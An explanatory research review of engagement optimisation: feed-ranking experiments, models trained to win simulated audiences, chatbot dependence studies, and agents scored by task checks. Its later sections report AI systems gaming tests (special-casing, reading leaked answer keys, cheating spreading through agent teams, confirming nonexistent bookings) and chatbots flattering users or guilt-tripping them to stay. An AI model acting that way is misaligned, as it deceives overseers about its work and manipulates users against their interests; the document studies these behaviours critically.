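*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. A platform has the same problem as the host because it can observe what people consume but has to guess what they want.

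Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. An item is worth v on average to the considered self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. It follows that

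expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

Here 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the user wanted, and p/(1 − p) is the number they consumed on impulse after that. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average.

| Chance that an item triggers the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
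|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

When a platform moves towards more impulsive content, sessions grow from 10 items to 14, but their value to the user falls by four fifths. At p = 0.9, the user's considered self expects to lose by opening the app and stops opening it, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey", and engagement drops to zero. A platform can't tell from session length that value has fallen, because sessions would also reach 14 items, with a value of 7, if the content stayed interesting for longer (q of about 0.93, with p at 0).

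The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that what users do shows what they want, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix it. But the model does not show how much of a real feed is content people consume on impulse and how much is content they value on reflection.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's engagement-based feed with 806 users. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the feed would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then judged both sets, mixed in random order. The researchers did not assign people to different feeds, so the audit measures what the algorithm selected,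 not the effects of using it for months.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets normally vary.

| Readers' judgement | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
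| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which also made them feel a little happier. But the political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier, and people wanted them less. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company judging the feed by time spent would have had no reason to change it.

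Ranking by what people say they want can also favour the reader's own political side. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The reordered feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

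Feeds may promote posts that conflict with people's stated values partly because people reply to those posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the posts from those accounts that the algorithm was more likely to promote went against their values (correlation −0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values, but their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs. X's published 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may get more posts like it.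 The study did not test this explanation causally, and its data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats, but the feed slightly matched Republicans' values.

### Rearranging real feeds

Researchers can now change what people see without a platform's permission by using a browser extension to reorder the feed as it loads. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarisation is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some people fewer of them and others more.

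The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) reports that after a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margin of error on the first result runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People with the milder feed were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while reading, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of the feed, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91%. Time on X, daily sessions and likes did not change significantly.

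*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer experiment, found effects of similar size. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. One alternative promoted posts showing compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from 95 credible sources. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees.

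The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. If those outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this significant about 40% of the time. However, all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi's team had found something similar, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

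The alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 22 seconds and Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised use of X by 19 seconds. X's own ranking was therefore not the best available even at holding attention, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension worked on.

Other experiments found no effect on polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources. As Stray and colleagues recount, none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They also found no effect on polarisation or party loyalty.

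They did find an effect on opinions. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged (by 0.14 SD) and more conservative on policy and current events (by 0.12 SD). People who switched the other way did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them in the chronological feed. This is a small real-world case in which a recommender changed its users lastingly, though nothing suggests that it had learned to do so. Similarly, turning off Meta's algorithm might have changed nothing partly because people still followed the accounts they had already chosen.

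Each of these experiments changed what some people read without changing what everyone else wrote. If a platform reranked everybody's feed, politicians, journalists and influencers would have a reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues think this could matter more than the direct effect on readers.

### Training a model to win an audience

Creators already learn from what gets attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) automated that learning with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20, using profiles that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Training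 then made the model more likely to write like the version the majority chose. A second method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5% of sales contests, 53.0% of elections and 57.5% of contests for likes. Llama beat its own untrained version in 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4% of these contests, respectively. GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked the messages for problems.

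| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

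Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them slightly. El and Zou's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs results from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from one training method and the 14% rise in misrepresentation from the other, and the election figures combine Llama's vote result with Qwen's disinformation result.

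The checks were narrow. GPT-4o counted any number or statistic that was not in the source as disinformation. This rule catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a lie without numbers. GPT-4o identified populism by phrases such as "take back", which honest politicians also use. Human annotators reviewed 20 messages for each problem and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though it missed four of the ten messages they judged to encourage unsafe acts.

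El and Zou instructed every model to stay faithful to its source, but most problems still increased. They didn't run the experiment without that instruction, so the results don't show whether it helped. When age, education and income replaced the life stories in the audience profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but unsupported figures in speeches no longer rose on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

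The unsupported figures also can't explain most of Qwen's success on social media. Even if every post containing one won its contest, the other 95% of posts must still have won about 55% of theirs. A company could probably screen out posts with unsupported figures and keep most of the gain, though El and Zou did not try this.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one's, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But they saw only the pitches, so they could not tell when a detail was invented. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone without any basis in the product description.

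El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom" between competitors. They did not simulate firms reacting to one another, but their results show how such a race could start. If one influencer uses the trained Qwen and wins 57.5% of contests for likes, a rival using the untrained version falls from 50% to 42.5% without changing anything, which gives the rival a reason to train too. Once both have trained, each is back at 50%, and their readers see nearly three times as many unsupported figures as before.

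### Cheap content and crowded feeds

AI generation intensifies this competition because each attempt takes less work. Suppose one video in a hundred takes off. Someone who makes three a week will have a success about every eight months on average, while someone who generates fifty a day will have one every two days and can copy whatever worked.

AI-generated content is already common on some platforms. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, classed 294 of the first 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account as "AI slop", about three times the rate it found on YouTube. That count comes from only one account and doesn't measure whether the videos harm anyone. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram estimated that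 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation. People may have written many of those posts with some AI help.

Some of this material misleads people about who made it or what it shows. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) describes content mills producing thousands of patriotic videos about the US war against Iran. A July report listed on 404 Media's *AI Slop* page covers a supplement company that marketed its products on TikTok with AI-generated presenters, on the principle that a 50-year-old customer should see a 50-year-old avatar. People ran these operations and chose their subjects, so the cases are evidence of what creators do for reach, not evidence that any model has learned to pursue it.

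Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that platforms encourage people to use AI tools while trying to limit the resulting content. Meta has even opened a feed devoted to AI-generated video, which Dorn (2025) reviewed in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*.

### When audiences punish dishonesty

Audiences can also discourage fabricated or low-quality content. El and Zou note that real users know things from outside the post and may penalise fabrication, which could reduce the problem they found. Llama's unsupported figures on social media became rarer with training, so even their simulated audience didn't always reward fabrication. 404 Media reports that LinkedIn has added a button that lets readers mark a post as "Seems Like AI Slop".

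However, people can punish a false claim only if they notice it. A customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review, but a reader who sees a death toll of 80 instead of 78 will probably never find out. Even if a reader does notice and replies with a correction, that reply may count in the post's favour on X.

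## Does optimising for engagement make people dependent on AI?

It may do so for some people, but no published study has tested this directly by comparing users of a chatbot trained for engagement with users of one trained for something else. In existing studies, people became more attached within a month to a chatbot with a warmer, more personal manner. The heaviest users also reported the most dependence, though this could have other causes. Many people also get comfort from chatbots, at least for a while.

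### What counts as dependence

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort and feeling distressed without it. People can also rely on AI to settle their decisions, or lose a skill because they have stopped practising it. These problems can occur separately. For example, a programmer who uses AI to write code may forget how to write it without needing the tool for comfort.

Researchers measure emotional dependence with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, scored it from 1 to 5, based on people's distress at being separated from the chatbot and their sense of needing it. They used a separate scale for problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that does harm. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*,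 measured reliance by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. Neither study measured loss of skill, which requires testing what people can do without AI before and after a period of using it. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavy use for practical advice might weaken people's confidence in their own decisions, but they leave that to future research.

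Compulsive AI use has no formal diagnosis, although the World Health Organization recognises gambling and gaming disorders. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself a disorder, but use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, put it before other priorities or continue despite real harm.

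The questionnaires may also miss some people who are dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing dependence scales did not match participants' own reports of being dependent. How often people used a chatbot, and how that changed over time, seemed more informative than the length of each session. A company that looked only for long sessions could overlook someone who briefly asks for reassurance thirty times a day.

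### How common it is

People commonly use chatbots for comfort. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, with 4% doing so daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship. In the United States, 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

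Signs of dependence are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The category covers people who seem attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Gizmodo calculated that 0.15% of users was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate. The same rate would give 1.8 million people among the 1.2 billion weekly users that ChatGPT had in October 2026, but it may have fallen because OpenAI has been training its models to discourage such attachment.

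The 0.15% figure is itself uncertain, because even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of a rare condition. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. The software could also miss people who are dependent but never say anything that reveals it.

### What OpenAI and MIT found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out the best-known research on this question in late 2024. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, surveyed people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Of the 4,076 replies, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of voice users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by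 changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to reply.

The researchers also used software to look for signs of emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 power users. Most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed them in more than half. An average across all users would hide this small group. Over three months, emotional content mostly stayed level or declined, though it increased for some people. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in their lives caused the increase.

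Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, and 981 finished it. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an "engaging" voice that was warmer and more expressive. They also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Everyone was supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

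| Outcome and scale | Association with more daily use | Engaging voice compared with text, at equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.04 |

These regression coefficients are all small. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent at the end, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this part of the study shows only a correlation.

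People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. The table shows less dependence with the engaging voice, which seems to contradict the idea that engaging designs create dependence, but Fang and colleagues compared people at equal levels of use, even though the voice itself increased use. If longer conversations make people dependent, adjusting for their length removes that effect from the comparison. A better test would compare everyone assigned to each version, without that adjustment.

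Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays, rather than chatbot use, might explain both changes. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial also included little heavy use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and for months the company did not act on the researchers' suggestion of break reminders.

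### Why heavy users look lonelier

Lonely people may use chatbots more because they are lonely, so a correlation between heavy use and loneliness can be misleading. Suppose that 200 of a hypothetical 1,000 users are lonely and that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely users but only a tenth of the others become heavy users, 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) will be lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%). Heavy users would be more than four times as likely as light users to be lonely, even though limiting their use would not make any of them less lonely.

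Phang and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of selection is strong. On the ordinary ChatGPT service, most signs of emotional content were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. The two settings differed in other ways, but a likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

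A widely reported paper from August 2026 has the same problem. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), it found that people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The blog concludes that confiding in a machine works "in the wrong direction". But unhappy people with nobody else to talk to have the most to confide, so the same pattern would appear even if confiding helped them a little. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Using the chatbot had made this person's existing lack of support more obvious.

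Following people over time helps separate cause from effect, but doesn't fully do so. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a review published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. In that study, people who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later, but early companionship did not predict more intensive use.

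*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that dependence often grows out of routine use, without people seeking a companion. Many of the 18 Americans in Vecchione, Ye and colleagues' *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) began with work or study tasks and gradually started talking about their relationships and distress. Still, an event such as a divorce or a move to a new city for work could increase both chatbot use and loneliness over the same months.

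### A chatbot made warmer by degrees

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differed in how much they sought a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it writes to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made Llama-3.1-70B joke, express emotions, claim life experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 was the unaltered model.

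The 2,028 participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics. The effects below compare the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 |
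| How helpful they found it | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

On the first day, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting a thing more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction.

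The pattern appeared in 23% of participants. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who had the relationship-seeking chatbot and also discussed emotional topics, it was one more in every 11, compared with people who had neither. This is the best causal evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment. But someone could fit the pattern with only slight changes in mild feelings, so the result is much weaker than a finding of harmful dependence. The increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and may have been little more than ordinary sadness at something ending.

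Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, a measure that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so any average benefit or harm over a month was very small at most. The trial could still have missed serious harm to a few people, because a trial of this size would contain only about three people at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%.

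Users rated the version with a strength of +0.5 highest for both engagement and attachment, and liked the most effusive version less. A company choosing between these five chatbots by how engaging users found them would therefore pick the one that created the most attachment, even if nobody at the company wanted users to become attached. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3 on the same strength scale, but Kirk and colleagues did not investigate whether engagement training was the cause.

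### Relief from loneliness

Chatbots help some people feel less lonely. Moen describes experiments in which chatting briefly with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. JCOTS cites studies that found less loneliness, depression and anxiety, but these studies were small and lasted only days or weeks. Dolan reports a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. In Kirk's trial, people were in a better mood after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than a cold one, although the difference shrank over the month.

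The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed valued a listener who was always available, cost little and did not judge them. Some had given up therapy because they could not afford it, and others did not want to burden their friends. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found that some Reddit users who were isolated or dealing with trauma deliberately sought an affirming chatbot. For people in this position, the alternative to a chatbot may be no support at all. Heavy reliance can then be a reasonable response, and taking the chatbot away could leave them worse off.

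The benefits are less clear in longer trials and in those with a better comparison. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, but those who chatted with a supportive AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, in which depression and anxiety improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three.

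Giving up AI for a while may even reduce loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10) and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. AI use can evidently reduce human contact even when people aren't emotionally attached to AI. But the effect was modest, and participants knew whether they were giving up AI, which may have influenced their answers.

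These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can comfort someone on a lonely evening and also, over several months, replace the phone calls and favours that would have kept their friendships going.

### Flattering advice and difficult goodbyes

Sycophancy could make people rely on AI for judgement by making other people seem less agreeable. According to Noshin and colleagues, research by Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems agree with users far more than humans do, even about deceiving or manipulating someone, and that this validation makes users less willing to repair relationships. JCOTS describes an experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people, in which those who received uncritical affirmation from a chatbot found later conversations with people more effortful and were less satisfied with their social lives.

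Lonely users may receive the least criticism. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Models that condemned the behaviour when the story was about a third person withheld that judgement 28 to 46% of the time when the user told the same story as their own. Telling the models about the user's emotional state made most of them withhold criticism more often, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. These results suggest a vicious circle in which someone falls out with a friend, hears from a chatbot that the friend was wrong, does not make up with the friend, and so has more reason to talk to the chatbot. Li and colleagues tested only models, and the experiments on people each cover only part of this circle.

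Some companion apps also make it harder to leave. JCOTS lists replies that make users feel guilty about going or afraid of missing something, and replies that express sadness, such as "I'll miss you". Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that such manipulative replies kept companion app users talking after they had said goodbye. These replies raise the number of messages per session, so a company that selects for session length has an incentive to keep them.

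That does not show that training on engagement caused the replies, because a model playing a clingy partner may be imitating clingy partners in fiction. Optimisation can also have the opposite effect. When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Longer conversations don't necessarily mean dependence either, since some people who feel manipulated will delete the app.

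### Is the optimisation to blame?

Engagement optimisation causes dependence only if it changes how a chatbot behaves and the new behaviour makes people dependent who would not otherwise have been. Meta's live tests and training on simulated users provide good evidence that optimisation changes behaviour. There is also some evidence that warmth and flattery increase attachment and reliance. But none of these studies both varied the training and measured dependence. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they set their chatbots' warmth by hand.

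Combining the two sets of results requires assumptions that could be wrong. Engagement training might make a chatbot more useful or funnier without making it warmer. It might make the chatbot warmer, but not enough to do much harm. Or most dependence might come from features that every capable chatbot has, such as being available at any hour, in which case changing the training objective would make little difference.

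JCOTS similarly finds little support for general, population-level causal links between design features and emotional harm, partly because the technology is so new. It also sees an emerging consensus among scholars that engagement-maximising design is a policy concern. That concern rests partly on severe cases. One study that JCOTS cites examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them, and found constant flattery and claims of sentience. The study can describe those conversations, but it has no comparison group of unharmed users. The commission still recommends legislation, because the worst harms are extreme and companies control most of the data that could settle whether design features cause harm.

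### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would randomise the training objective. A company would start with one model and train several copies to raise retention. It would train several other copies with the same method and amount of data, but reward them when users say a month later that the conversations helped. Each objective needs several copies because a single training run can go wrong in its own way, as happened with version 12 of Meta's characters. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant one of these chatbots for at least six months, without telling participants or assessors which kind it was. Another group with no companion chatbot would show whether either kind is better than none.

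Every few months, the researchers would measure emotional dependence, loneliness and time spent with other people, and test what participants could do without AI. Near the end, they would ask everyone to stop using the chatbot for two weeks and record who could not. They would compare participants by assigned group, including those who quit, and would not adjust for time spent using the chatbot, since extra time is one way the training might do harm.

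The experiment would have to be large. If 0.15% of people became seriously attached to the ordinary chatbot and engagement training doubled that rate, researchers would need roughly 16,000 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be more than seven times the size of Kirk's whole trial and about 60% larger than the groups of 10,000 that Chai used to test its reward models. Detecting differences in average questionnaire scores would take far fewer people.

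Ethics is a greater obstacle to such an experiment than size. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which ordinary A/B tests do not require. Researchers would also have to monitor participants and withdraw anyone being harmed. These safeguards would probably make severe dependence rarer in the experiment than among ordinary users, so researchers would have to interpret a reassuring result cautiously.

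## What goes wrong when agents are rewarded for finishing tasks?

An AI agent that writes code or searches documents is usually scored by a check on the finished work. The check covers only part of what the developer wants, and agents sometimes pass it without doing the job. Some have broken explicit rules to pass, especially when the task was impossible. Training on such checks may still seem safer than training on heart reactions or return visits, because an agent can raise its score without flattering anyone or changing what anyone wants.

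### Four tests and a leap year

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that should return the number of days in February but always returns 28. A test file checks four years: 1900 and 2023, which had 28 days, and 2000 and 2024, which had 29. A genuine but incomplete repair returns 29 whenever the year is divisible by 4. It fails the test for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The agent could instead pass all four tests by writing code that returns 29 for 2000 and 2024 and 28 for every other year, which programmers call special-casing the tests.

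| Code | Tests passed | Correct answers for 2001–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, always 28 | 2 of 4 | 76 |
| Honest partial repair | 3 of 4 | 99 |
| Special-cased | 4 of 4 | 77 |

The special-cased code gets a perfect score, though it is hardly better than the code it replaced. The honest but incomplete repair would score zero under all-or-nothing scoring. Today's agents know the leap-year rule, but they have the same choice whenever they can't fully repair the code.

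A mistake in the tests makes this worse. If the file wrongly expects 29 days for February 2023, correct code fails a test, and only special-cased code can pass all four tests.

Other checks have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues list shortcuts such as copying a reference solution, or calling a search tool but then guessing the answer. An AI grader can mistake different wording for better work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a revision to a defect-finding agent raised its score, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. Customer ratings can also be wrong. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant on simulated users, and it earned good ratings for confirming bookings that did not exist.

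Developers also give agents limits, such as files they must not open. If the score ignores these limits, keeping to them can only lower the chance of a pass. Let p be the chance of passing within the limits and q the chance of passing by ignoring them. Suppose that the developer catches a breach with probability c and then deducts L from the score. Ignoring the limits raises the expected score when

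q − p > c·L

Suppose c is 0.1 and L is 2, so c·L is 0.2. On a task where p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, the agent scores better by keeping to the limits, because 0.7 is more than 0.8 − 0.2. On an impossible task p is 0, so the agent scores better by breaking the limits whenever q is above 0.2. An honest report that the task is impossible often earns no more than a failed attempt.

### Reward hacking without retraining

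An agent can respond to a score even if nobody trains it on that score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking that develops in training from reward hacking during use. During use, the model's weights stay fixed, but feedback accumulates in its context (the text it works from), and the model adapts to that feedback. Pan and colleagues described this in-context reward hacking in 2024.

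For example, an agent that answers complaints for a shop might receive a count each evening of how many customers have closed their complaints. If it finds that complaints close sooner when it promises a refund, it might record this in its notes and promise more refunds. The closure rate would rise, but so would the amount owed for refunds the shop never authorised. Tests before launch would not have revealed the problem, because the agent had not yet written those notes.

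*COBALT* (2026) studied how models respond to incorrect tests when writing code. The models could edit their own code but not the tests, so a model that had already written a correct program had to stick with it despite repeated feedback that it was wrong. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the bad tests. Adding examples of wrong feedback to their training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

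An agent can also cheat within a single run if it comes across the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents could read an answer key left behind by earlier evaluations, and they passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test. With the key removed and no tools available, the same skill passed 32 cases (68.1%). The perfect score was evidence of cheating because one case was impossible to pass honestly.

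Memory makes such shortcuts persist. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with the solution hidden where they could find it and memory carried over between games. Two of the five models never cheated in this set-up. The others often took several games to find the hidden solution, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again. This may be because their memory now contained a method that worked, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's description of hacking as "addictive".

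### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's shortcut can become part of another's context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, as in the leap-year example. Their instructions forbade special-casing and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

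When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted but did not cancel the rule against cheating. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

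Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in their team's shared record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably exaggerates the cheat's influence, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat anyway. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because it set the number of accepted cheats in the record.

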